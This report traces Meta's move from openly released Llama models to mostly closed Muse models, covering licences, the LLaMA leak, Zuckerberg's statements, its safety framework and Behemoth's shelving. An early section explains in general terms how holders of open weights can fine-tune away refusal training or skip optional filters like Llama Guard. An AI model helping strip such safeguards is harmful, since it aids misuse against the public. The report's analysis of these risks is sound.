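# Meta's Retreat from Open-Sourcing Its Most Capable AI Models

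## What did Meta release openly before 2025, and on what safety terms?

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, builds large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. From 2023 to early 2025, it let anyone download its best models, the Llama family. In 2025, Meta shelved the largest Llama model, Llama 4 Behemoth, and Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, wrote that the company would be careful about what it open-sourced. Its next flagship, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 as a closed model, which people could use only through Meta's own services.

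Releasing a model openly matters for safety because the developer gives up most of its control over the model on the day of release. A developer that keeps the model can monitor how people use it, change it or switch it off, and can promise to do so. Meta's early releases came with more limited safety terms, which consisted of tests before release, a licence, and some optional tools for people who downloaded the models.

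### Weights, and what a download allows

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Developers write "7B" for seven billion parameters. When someone types a question, ordinary software turns the words into numbers and combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions. This produces a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

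That software is short and easy to obtain, but the weights are expensive to produce. Meta trained the 405B version of Llama 3.1 on more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips and over 15 trillion tokens of text, according to its *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024). The result is a set of files. At two bytes per weight, the 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The smallest model of the first LLaMA generation takes up about 14 gigabytes.

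Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, usually under a licence. They can then run the model on a rented server or a machine at home without sending Meta any data. They can also fine-tune it for a new task by training it a little further on their own examples. Medical developers, for instance, adapted Llama to help guide clinical decisions.

Fine-tuning works just as well for purposes the developer opposes. A chat model refuses to help with a bomb because its developer trained it on examples of refusing, and that training is stored in the model's weights. Someone who has the weights can train the model on examples of complying. They may not even need to, because with Llama 2, Meta (2023) published both chat versions, which had gone through safety training and red-teaming (testers attacking the model with hostile prompts), and the raw pretrained versions, which had not. The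 filters that Meta offered with later models are separate programs. One of them, Llama Guard, checks what goes into a model and what comes out, as Meta explained in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Whoever runs the model decides whether to install it, so a criminal can leave it out.

A developer also can't take back weights it has released, as Meta found with its first release, LLaMA. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta's announcement in February 2023, offered the model only to researchers, case by case and under a noncommercial licence, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that a user of the message board 4chan soon posted a link to the whole package. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people copy a file from one another's computers, so Meta had no central copy to delete. The Fortune journalist Guzman (2023) wrote in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens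 debate over open or closed A.I.* that anyone could now download the model, tamper with it and deploy it however they wished. A company that runs a closed model can fix a fault for every user overnight or cut off an abusive customer, but a fix to released weights reaches only the people who choose to install it.

### The releases

Meta said after the leak that it would not give up open research, and in July 2023 it stopped reserving its models for researchers. Meta's announcements, its *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* (2024), and two catalogue pages, Microsoft's *Llama 2 7b* and Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*, trace the series:

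- LLaMA, 24 February 2023: 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B, for approved researchers
- Llama 2, 18 July 2023: 7B, 13B and 70B, free for research and most commercial use, like everything after it
- Llama 3, 18 April 2024: 8B and 70B
- Llama 3.1, 23 July 2024: 8B, 70B and 405B
- Llama 3.2, 25 September 2024: 1B, 3B, 11B and 90B, the larger two able to take in images
- Llama 3.3, 6 December 2024: 70B
- Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, 5 April 2025: 109B and 400B

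Scout and Maverick are mixture-of-experts models. They use only 17 billion of their weights for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run them, though all the weights still have to fit in memory. Meta previewed the much larger Behemoth on the same day but did not release it because it was still training.

Llama 3.1 405B, released in the summer of 2024, was the high point of Meta's open releases. Meta called it the first openly available model to rival the best closed ones, and outside measurements support this. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, and its *Llama 3.1-405B* page ranks the model second of the 67 it was tracking on the day of release. The model scored 128, equal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and two points below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It now ranks 169th of 248. Meta had therefore openly released a frontier model, one at or near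 the highest level of general ability at the time. People had by then downloaded Llama models more than 300 million times.

### Open weights and open source

Meta called all of this "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the definition most of the software world uses, objected. Under that definition, a licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, or restrict the field in which people use the software. The Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* found that the Llama 2 licence failed on both counts, and argued that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

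A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users when a Llama version came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Fortune (2023) noted that the oddly specific number seemed to shut out a few of Meta's social media rivals, including Snapchat, which had 750 million users. The clause remained in Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025), alongside milder requirements to display "Built with Llama" and to put "Llama" at the start of the name of any published model trained with its help.

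The limits on use are in a separate acceptable use policy, which forms part of the licence. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits spam, impersonation and fake reviews, for example. Meta also bans using Llama to operate critical infrastructure. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page explains that an electric company may not use Llama to help manage a city's grid. The Open Source Initiative objected that nobody can know in advance which uses will turn out well. It pointed out that Linux ended up in medical devices and rockets because no licence prevented those uses.

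Later versions added a geographical limit. By Meta's account, it excludes only people and companies based in the EU, and only from the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text). The Open Source Initiative's second post, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, overstates this somewhat in protesting that Meta now excluded anyone in the European Union. Llama 4 also lacked a datasheet, the document that describes a model's training data, according to the European Open Source AI Index (2025).

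Llama models are accurately described as "open-weight". Meta addresses whether they are open source on its FAQ page, where it says they come under "a bespoke commercial license".

Once somebody had downloaded a Llama model, the licence was Meta's only means of controlling how they used it. If a user broke the terms, Meta could end the agreement, and the user then had to delete the model. But Meta also states, on the same FAQ page, that it cannot see a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless the user shares them. Because Meta cannot monitor use, the licence's bans will restrain a business with a legal department but do very little about an anonymous downloader with bad intentions.

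### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Zuckerberg explained the reasoning in an open letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He argued that openness was good for developers, for Meta and for the world. Developers could adapt a model to their own needs and keep their data private, he wrote, and power over the technology would not be concentrated in a few companies.

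The claim about Meta needed more defending, since giving away something so expensive looks like bad business. Zuckerberg had two answers. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes him as expecting AI development to stay so competitive that publishing any one model would not give away a large advantage over the next best. He also said that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so a free Llama did not undercut its revenue as it would for a company that relied on subscriptions. Doubters thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a powerful free model, AFP reported in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024). These accounts are compatible, because a company that is behind and earns its money elsewhere loses little by making its rivals' main product cheap. The business case therefore depended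 on Meta remaining in that position.

Zuckerberg wrote that "open source AI will be safer than the alternatives". One of his arguments, which Meta had already made when it released Llama 2, was that thousands of outsiders would test the models and find faults faster than one company could. That seems right, although finding a fault does not repair the copies already in circulation. He also thought hostile states would probably manage to steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mostly keep the models from everybody else.

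The central claim, though, was that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. Whether that is true depends on the threat. It is at least plausible in computer security, because a defender can run the same model on its own code for longer than an attacker with less computing power can. It is much less plausible for a biological weapon, because the defence consists of vaccines and hospitals, which a bigger data centre does not supply in time.

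Another argument for releasing Llama 3.1 was that the model could not do much damage. Meta's researchers tested this with an uplift study, which measures how much a model adds to what people could do without it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how novice and expert attackers tried a simulated hacking challenge with internet access, then a second one of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Meta reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) that the model did not appear to raise their success rate significantly over web search alone.

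This is better evidence than anything in the letter, but it covers only one model in 2024. Meta's safety training had clear gaps even before anyone tampered with it. In another test, the 405B model complied with 10.4% of prompts that asked it to run malicious code, compared with 3.8% for the 70B. The release was defensible because the uplift was low, and a more capable successor may provide more. A year after the letter, Zuckerberg was writing about safety concerns and the need to be careful about what to open-source, though The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by August 2026 he was arguing for openness again.

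### The first safety framework

Until 2025, Meta chose safety measures separately for each release. Llama 2 came with a guide to responsible use, and with Llama 3, Meta (2024) added new tools, including a second version of Llama Guard. Meta did not publicly state what test results would lead it to withhold a model.

A safety framework is meant to fill that gap. In it, a developer publishes how it will test its models for catastrophic risks and what it will do about the results. AI companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, each agreed to write one. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025.

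In that document, Meta (2025) considered only catastrophes involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Meta starts from an outcome it wants to prevent, works out how someone might use a model to cause it, and then tests whether the model would really help. The Center for AI Policy commended Meta for honouring its Seoul commitment but thought it strange that the framework dealt only with misuse by people when AI agents, which act with less supervision, were coming soon.

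Under the framework, Meta already planned to keep a model in-house if it judged the model's risk to be "high", and to work on reducing that risk. Meta also defined a category called "closed deployment", for models that run only inside the company or its products.

Some statements in such a document are testable promises, meaning public commitments worded so that an outsider could in principle tell whether the company kept them. The Seoul pledge to publish a framework is an example, since anyone could check whether the framework existed. In the framework, Meta wrote only that it intended to "continue to openly release models." It gave no date and named no model, so this statement is not a testable promise.

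A breach is a failure to keep a testable promise. Meta would commit one if its own reviewers rated a model "high" and it published the weights anyway, without first changing its rules. If the reviewers tested a model honestly and rated it safe, and a criminal then found a use for it that nobody had foreseen, that would be an accident, however bad the consequences. A policy change that the company announces in advance isn't a breach either, even if the new policy is weaker.

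## What changed at Meta during 2025?

On Meta's January 2025 earnings call, Zuckerberg said that the company had built Llama 3 to make open models competitive with closed ones, and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (Willison, 2025). By December, people inside Meta were telling reporters that the next flagship model might be closed.

Meta explained little of this in public. Most of the detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, and for much of the year their accounts differed from the company's. Both deserve some suspicion, because an employee may know only one team's side of a project or want to blame another team for its failure, and a company spending tens of billions of dollars on AI has reasons to play down trouble. But only on-the-record statements by Zuckerberg and Meta's spokespeople can count as promises.

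### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta previewed Behemoth on 5 April 2025, the day it released two smaller Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. According to Meta, Behemoth had nearly two trillion weights, about five times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. At two bytes per weight, the files would take up about 4 terabytes. Like Scout and Maverick, Behemoth was a mixture-of-experts model. It used 288 billion of its weights for each token, compared with 17 billion for Maverick, so it needed roughly 17 times as much computation per token. Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 chips, about twice as many as it had used for the 405B. Zuckerberg said he was not aware of anyone training a larger model, R&D World reported.

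Few people could afford to run such a model, and Meta presented it mainly as a teacher for smaller ones, through a technique called distillation. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict the next word in a text. If the text reads "She poured the tea into the" and the next word is "cup", the model learns to make "cup" more likely. In distillation, the smaller model also sees the probabilities that the larger one gave to every possible next word, for example 60% for "cup", 20% for "mug" and 2% for "sink". The smaller model therefore learns that "mug" would have been a good answer and "sink" a strange but possible one, which it could not have learned from "cup" alone.

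Training then reduces a combined error, which in its general form is:

error = w × (distance from the teacher's probabilities) + (1 − w) × (error on the actual next word)

The number w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student imitates the teacher. Meta said it had developed a new version of this formula in which the balance shifts during training. It did not publish the details, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an account of the launch by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

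Running Behemoth, a teacher model with two trillion weights, over trillions of words would normally take a great deal of computation. Meta avoided most of this by distilling Maverick while Behemoth was still in training. Behemoth already had to make predictions about the training text to learn from it, and Meta reused those predictions to teach Maverick. Meta had to run Behemoth separately only on the extra text that Maverick alone was trained on. Anyone who downloaded Maverick therefore got some of what Behemoth had learned, and Meta said the method substantially improved Maverick's quality.

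Behemoth also needed a second stage of training to turn it from a predictor of text into a useful assistant. Developers usually start by showing the model example answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Meta wrote that Behemoth's size forced it to overhaul the whole procedure. It discarded 95% of its example answers to keep only the best, compared with about half for the smaller models, and rebuilt the software that ran the reinforcement learning.

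Meta said that Behemoth outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. It named two of them, MATH-500 (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Engadget's *Meta introduces Llama 4 with two new AI models available now* noted that Zuckerberg called Behemoth "the highest performing base model in the world", although Meta was still training it.

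Meta claimed the top results only among "non-reasoning models". A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, which helps most with mathematics and science, the subjects Meta had chosen for the comparison. By April 2025, OpenAI and Google had both released reasoning models, but Meta had not.

Nobody outside Meta could check Behemoth's scores either, because nobody outside had its weights. Outside checks had just proved useful with Maverick. Meta had advertised a high score for that model on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, but the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". According to R&D World, the news site TechCrunch found that Meta appeared to have customised this version for conversation and released a different one to the public. The public version stood in 35th place by the end of April. Outsiders could discover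 the gap because they were able to test the public version.

### The delays

For the rest of April, Meta's public statements about Behemoth were confident. On 29 April, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an interview published as *Mark Zuckerberg*, that Behemoth was "coming up" and would be Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier". (That understates how capable Llama 3.1 405B was, since Epoch AI had ranked it second in the world on its release.) The next day, Meta (2025) told investors that it had more models on the way, including "the massive Llama 4 behemoth model".

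Zuckerberg told Patel that Behemoth's size was awkward, but at this point he was treating it as a problem to solve after release. Meta had needed to build new infrastructure just to finish training the model, and he was still trying to work out how an average developer would use it. His answer was distillation. He said a developer could capture perhaps 90 or 95% of a big model's intelligence in a model a tenth of the size, and that this was "the whole value" of Behemoth.

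He also gave a reason for Meta to keep publishing its models even if other companies published theirs. He suspected that some of them did so only to compete with Meta, and would stop if Meta did. His example was Android, Google's phone software, which he said started out open and became increasingly closed because it had no open rival. "We just need to be careful about relying on that continued behavior," he said, and three months later he also used the word "careful" about Meta's own releases.

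On 15 May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth, a story Babu (2025) summarised for Reuters in *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports*. According to people familiar with the matter, Meta had first planned internally to release the model in April, at its developer conference, then moved the target to June, and was now aiming for the autumn or later. Engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and some staff doubted that it improved enough on earlier versions to justify a release.

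SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025) also cited the Journal as reporting that people at Meta feared the model would not live up to the company's earlier claims. That worry is odd, since the model had already beaten its rivals on the April benchmarks. One explanation is that those benchmarks, which emphasized mathematics and science, captured only part of what makes a model good. Zuckerberg had told Patel that many benchmarks were "quite easily gameable" and that chasing them had led Meta astray.

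The Journal's sources also said senior executives were frustrated with the Llama 4 team and blamed it for the lack of progress. Meta did not comment, according to *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025). Nusca pointed out that OpenAI had also run into limits with its flagship models, so the Llama team may not have been entirely to blame.

In June, Meta set up a new organisation to build its most advanced AI. On 14 July, the New York Times reported that a few of the organisation's senior members, including Alexandr Wang, Meta's new chief AI officer, had talked the week before about abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. According to a summary by the financial site Investing.com, reposted in Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*, Meta had finished training Behemoth but had held it back because it performed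 poorly in internal tests. The teams working on it stopped running new tests after the new lab's launch. The summary also described the talks as preliminary, with no final decision made and any change subject to Zuckerberg's approval.

So the Times was describing a conversation among people who could not settle the question themselves. Its report that testing had stopped is stronger evidence. A company that still intends to release a model has to keep testing it for quality and safety, so by July Meta probably no longer planned to release Behemoth.

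CNBC reported on the same debate in July. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's "position on open source AI is unchanged", according to CNBC's December retrospective, *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025). The reply reveals little, because Meta's published position, in its February 2025 safety framework, was that it intended to keep releasing models openly. Meta could withhold its best model, release a smaller one and still truthfully say that this position had not changed. In the words CNBC quoted, the spokesperson did not deny that the discussions had taken place.

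On Meta's earnings call of 30 July, an analyst asked how the next models would help Meta's chatbot, "particularly with Behemoth coming online at some point" (*Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025). Zuckerberg said he would not go deep into the roadmap, then talked about moving from Llama 4 to Llama 4.1 without mentioning Behemoth. According to a later Notebookcheck article, Meta abandoned the model after disappointing tests and started over under Wang.

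### Whether shelving Behemoth broke a promise

Meta never publicly committed to a release date for Behemoth, as Nusca noted when the first delay was reported. In its announcement, the company wrote that it was "not yet releasing" Behemoth because the model was still training. DeepLearning.AI listed the release date among the details Meta had not disclosed. Zuckerberg said the model was "coming up" and "on the way" without giving a date. April, June and the autumn were internal targets that became public only through leaks.

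"Not yet" is too vague to be a testable promise, so shelving the model was not a breach.

Developers still had good reason to expect Behemoth's release. Meta had released two smaller Llama 3 models in April 2024 and the 405B model that July, and Zuckerberg told Patel that the company had a similar roadmap for 2025. In a video for the Llama 4 launch, he said that Meta's goal was to build the world's leading AI and "open source it", according to OODA Loop's *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4*. Someone who planned a product around Behemoth could fairly complain that Meta had advertised a model it never delivered. But that complaint is about Meta's candor, and it would apply equally to any company that showed off a product and quietly dropped it.

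Other Llama models were in the same position. Zuckerberg told Patel that a small model code-named "Little Llama" was coming "probably over the next few months", the closest he came to giving a date. He also said a Llama 4 reasoning model would come out "at some point". On the July call, he reported "good progress towards Llama 4.1 and 4.2". Neither appears in the model menu on Meta's developer site, where the *Llama 4* page still presents Llama 4 as the latest generation.

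Shelving Behemoth did not conflict with Meta's safety framework, which limits what the company may release but never requires it to release anything. Meta had also acted on its stated intention to keep publishing models by releasing Scout and Maverick two months after the framework. Reuters and Investing.com, in their accounts of the May and July stories, attributed the delay to weak performance and did not mention a worrying safety test. So although Behemoth was the first sign of Meta's retreat from openness, there is no evidence that Meta held it back for safety reasons.

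### The memo of 30 July

Zuckerberg published a short memo, *Personal Superintelligence*, on the morning of Meta's July earnings call, and in it he gave safety as a reason for holding some work back. On the call, he defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. He wrote in the memo that it was "now in sight", and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal version that knew them well and helped them pursue their own goals. He wrote that competitors, whom he did not name, instead wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work.

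The passage that made news is four sentences near the end. Zuckerberg wrote that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared as broadly as possible. But he said it would raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to work hard to reduce the risks and be "careful about what we choose to open source". He added that building a free society still meant trying to empower people as much as possible.

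Taken literally, Zuckerberg's statement commits Meta to almost nothing. He was writing about superintelligence, which Meta did not have, and he did not mention Llama or announce that any model would be closed. He gave no test for whether the company had been careful enough. He also did not refer to the framework Meta had published six months earlier, which at least specified the dangers it covered and the level of risk at which Meta would keep a model in-house.

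Zuckerberg also did not explain what the new safety concerns were. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to'* (Nolan, 2025) counts among them the danger that AI could become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". But Zuckerberg used that phrase in a later paragraph, about what the world might do with superintelligence over the rest of the decade. That danger has little to do with open weights, because a closed model can replace workers just as well as an open one. He did not mention the usual worry about open weights, which is that criminals will remove a model's safety training.

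In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg presented openness as the way to spread both the benefits of AI and the power over it. But in the memo, he wanted to share the *benefits*, which a company can do without giving anyone the weights. He closed by saying that Meta could deliver new technology to billions of people "across our products". A personal assistant that runs on Meta's servers would fit that description. Its users could direct it towards their own goals, but Meta would keep the weights and the control that comes with them. The memo therefore left room for a closed flagship model, even though most of it is about empowering individuals.

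### What Zuckerberg told investors

On the call that afternoon, Doug Anmuth, a JPMorgan analyst, asked whether Zuckerberg's thinking on open source had changed. "I don't think that our thinking has particularly changed on this," Zuckerberg replied. He expected Meta to continue producing leading open models while withholding some of its work, as it always had. He then described two trends that might affect that choice. Some models were becoming too big to be practical for most other people to use, and real superintelligence would bring "a whole different set of safety concerns".

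The largest model that Meta announced in each earlier Llama generation had always reached people outside the company, although Meta had never released everything. It had offered the first LLaMA only to approved researchers, and its framework allowed for models that would run only inside the company or its products. Zuckerberg's answer was consistent with publishing the best model while keeping some research private, but also with the different policy of keeping the best model private and publishing others.

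The remark about size marked a change from April, when he had told Patel that Meta was trying to make a huge model useful to ordinary developers, who could distil it into smaller ones. In July, he said that Meta would "wrestle with" whether sharing such a model was helpful or was "really just primarily helping competitors". The concern is partly reasonable. If only a handful of companies can afford to run a model with two trillion weights, they gain the most from a free copy, and several of them compete with Meta. But cloud services weaken the argument, because they let developers use a model without owning the computers it runs on. Meta was already offering Scout and Maverick through cloud companies, which could have rented out access to a larger model too.

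Zuckerberg's July statement also contradicts his 2024 letter, which dismissed the idea that releasing a model would give away a large advantage. He said little had changed, but Engadget compared the two statements and rightly called the new one notably different. He did not rule out an open flagship model in July, but he now treated helping competitors as a reason not to publish, whereas in 2024 he had been happy to accept it.

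Meta's position on safety changed less. Nolan recalled that Zuckerberg had said on a podcast in 2024 that it might not be safe to open-source a model if AI's capabilities changed significantly. The February 2025 framework included the same exception in more detail. But an exception has more effect in the chief executive's own manifesto than in an interview or a policy document. A year earlier, his main argument had been that open AI would be safer than the alternatives, whereas the only sentence on open source in his manifesto was a warning to be careful with it.

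Zuckerberg did not tell investors what size of model was too big, or how close to superintelligence a model would have to be before the new concerns applied. Neither the memo nor the call therefore contains a testable promise about which models Meta would release. Both did warn that Meta might keep its best models to itself, so its later decision to do so did not contradict either statement.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

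Most of the people who would make that choice were new to the company. On 10 June, the New York Times reported that Meta was forming a lab to pursue superintelligence and that Wang would join it. Wang, then 28, ran Scale AI, which he had co-founded in 2016 to supply developers with data for training their models. Fortune (2025) saw the choice of Wang as a sign of Zuckerberg's confidence in him when Meta's AI work had struggled through several reorganisations.

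Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI as part of the arrangement. SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly forming superintelligence lab amid Llama 4 Behemoth delays* (2025) cited a report that Meta would pay $14.8 billion for 49% of the company, while CNBC later put the price at $14.3 billion. Meta told investors only that it had made a minority investment, which it included in the quarter's $15.1 billion total for such purchases.

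Zuckerberg said on the July call that Meta Superintelligence Labs combined the company's existing foundations and product teams, its long-standing research group FAIR, and a new lab for the next generation of models. Wang led the organisation. Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub, ran products and applied research, and Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, became chief scientist.

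Zuckerberg wanted the new lab to be small. He said hundreds or thousands of people could usefully work on Meta's advertising system because each could test one improvement without understanding the rest. For frontier research, he wanted "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head", with as much computing power per researcher as possible. Meta was building a data centre that would draw more than one gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and another that could grow to five gigawatts.

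Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was still working on Llama 4.1 and 4.2 "in parallel" with the next generation, which he expected to push the frontier "in the next year or so". But the managers responsible for Llama lost influence. According to CNBC's unnamed sources, Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, stopped overseeing the AI division after the poor reception of Llama 4. In August, Wang took charge of an elite unit, TBD Lab, which worked near Zuckerberg's office and stayed off the internal network where Meta's employees traditionally shared their work.

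In October, Meta cut 600 jobs from Meta Superintelligence Labs, including some at FAIR. CNBC's sources said the cuts played a key role in the departure of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who left to found a company. LeCun declined to comment. CNBC also reported that by then several of the new leaders had questioned the open-source strategy and favoured a more powerful proprietary model. Zuckerberg had the final say, and the model they were building would be the first test of what he had meant by "careful".

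### Avocado

CNBC reported that Zuckerberg gave Llama a whole section of his opening remarks on the January earnings call but mentioned it only once in October.

On 9 December, CNBC reported that TBD Lab was developing a successor code-named Avocado. People with knowledge of the project said it might be a closed model. They also said many employees had expected it before the end of the year, but Meta now planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026, after more work on its performance.

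A day later, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) gave a similar account, also from unnamed people, who expected Avocado in the spring and said that Meta might launch it as a closed model and sell access to it. Selling access would be a bigger change than closure alone, because Zuckerberg had argued in 2024 that Meta could afford to give Llama away since selling access to models was not its business. According to Bloomberg, he was now steering the company towards a model that customers would pay for and had become involved in the team's daily work.

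The two stories support each other on the main point, but less strongly than independent confirmations would, because some of the same people may have spoken to both outlets. Both said only that Meta *might* close the model. CNBC quoted a Meta spokesperson as saying that training was going according to plan, with "no meaningful timing changes", but the quoted reply did not address openness. In July, the company had insisted that its position on openness was unchanged.

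The unnamed sources turned out to be right about Avocado. In April 2026, Meta (2026) reported the release of Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes the model as proprietary.

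## Which of Meta's models are closed and which are open in late 2026?

Meta keeps most of its current models closed, including its best ones, but since August 2026 it has published the weights of two. Between April and early December it released ten language models under the Muse name:

| Model | Date (2026) | Access at release | Size | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Meta's apps; private preview for partners | Unknown | Proprietary |
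| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Paid interface | Unknown | Proprietary |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | Paid interface | 816B (inferred) | Proprietary |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Download | 30B | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Paid interface, then Meta's apps | 816B (inferred) | Proprietary |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Paid interface; Muse Code | Over 816B (inferred) | Proprietary |
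| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Muse Code subscribers | Over 816B (inferred) | Proprietary |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Download | 816B, 42B active | Muse Model License |
| Muse Ember | 9 November | Paid interface | Unknown | Proprietary |
| Muse Ember 1.1 | 8 December | Paid interface | Unknown | Proprietary |

According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page, the developer site also lists Muse Image and Muse Voice Transcribe, but these are specialised tools for pictures and speech.

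### The closed models

When Muse Spark launched in April, it was available at meta.ai and in the Meta AI app, and Meta planned to add it to WhatsApp, Instagram and its other products within weeks. Other companies could use it only through a "private API preview" that Meta offered to selected users. An API, or application programming interface, lets one company's software send requests to a model on another company's servers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell API access widely, so Fortune (2026) called Muse Spark "even more proprietary" than rivals' closed models.

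The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described Muse Spark as Meta's first AI model without open weights. That is fair for the company's flagship language models, excluding the unreleased Behemoth. Zuckerberg said at the time that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta released the first one four months later.

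Along with Muse Spark, Meta released Contemplating mode, which has several AI agents reason about the same problem in parallel. Meta built it to compete with the slowest and most thorough settings of its rivals' models, such as Gemini Deep Think and GPT Pro. The mode applies more computation to a question, so it has no separate weights for Meta to publish or withhold. Someone with a downloaded model could write software to do something similar.

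Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 in July, together with the Meta Model API. DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Sparks A Price War* reported that this was the first time Meta had sold access to its models, and described the company as now a low-cost competitor. Muse Spark 1.2 followed on 5 August, alongside Meta's coding agent, Muse Code. LLM Reference's *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), an entry in a model directory, listed the model as proprietary, with no released weights.

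Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September. Wang called it Meta's biggest jump in performance so far and said it was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Wheatley (2026), in *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*, reported that Artificial Analysis, an outside testing company, had ranked the model behind only two others, both from Anthropic. The version it ranked was in limited preview for Meta's partners.

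Six weeks later Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls "our most capable models". Developers can pay for Muse Wonder through the API, while Muse Wonder Full is available only to Muse Code subscribers. In November, Meta added Muse Ember, a small, cheap model for routine AI agent work, such as extracting data from long documents, at $0.10 per million input tokens.

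### The open models

Muse Glimmer, released on 10 August, was Meta's first open model in more than a year. It has 30 billion weights, which would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta reduced this to less than 20 gigabytes, mainly by compressing each weight to four bits, so the model can run on a personal computer with one ordinary graphics card. Meta said Glimmer beat two open models of similar size, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, on half of about two dozen benchmarks.

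Meta trained Glimmer on data generated by its closed Muse Spark models. This is a form of distillation, which Meta also used with Behemoth and Maverick. Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence (Hugging Face, 2026), which has no limits on revenue, number of users or purpose. Glimmer's terms are therefore looser than those of any Llama model.

Muse Spark Open is a much bigger release, with 816 billion weights, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B. It uses 42 billion of them for each token. It accepts text, images, audio and video, and can take in up to a million tokens at once. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it fits on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Seven hosting platforms offered it for rent on the first day. It is the largest language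 model Meta has published, so size alone has not turned out to be the obstacle that Zuckerberg suggested in July 2025.

### Which closed model it came from

The name "Muse Spark Open" doesn't identify which version of Muse Spark Meta opened, and people disagreed about it for a few days. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, quotes a passage from the model card, the technical description that accompanies the download, which calls the model an "open weights version" with extra safety training but gives no version number. Some observers suspected that the open model was Muse Spark 1.3, Meta's newest Spark model, damaged by the extra training.

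Muse Spark Open is derived from Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's engineers name 1.2 in the headline of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post on the website of the widely used AI software that Meta created. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) also names 1.2 as the starting point. This fits Wang's statement in August that Meta was preparing to release the weights of 1.2.

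The confusion probably arose because Muse Spark Open shares its base model with Muse Spark 1.3, as the PyTorch post mentions. A base model is the text predictor produced by the first and most expensive stage of training, before post-training turns it into an assistant. Meta can post-train one base several times and sell the results as different versions, which appears to be how 1.2 and 1.3 came about. Post-training changes the values of the weights but normally not their number, so both closed versions presumably have 816 billion weights too. Meta wrote that the Wonder models use larger base models than Muse Spark 1.3, which puts them above that figure.

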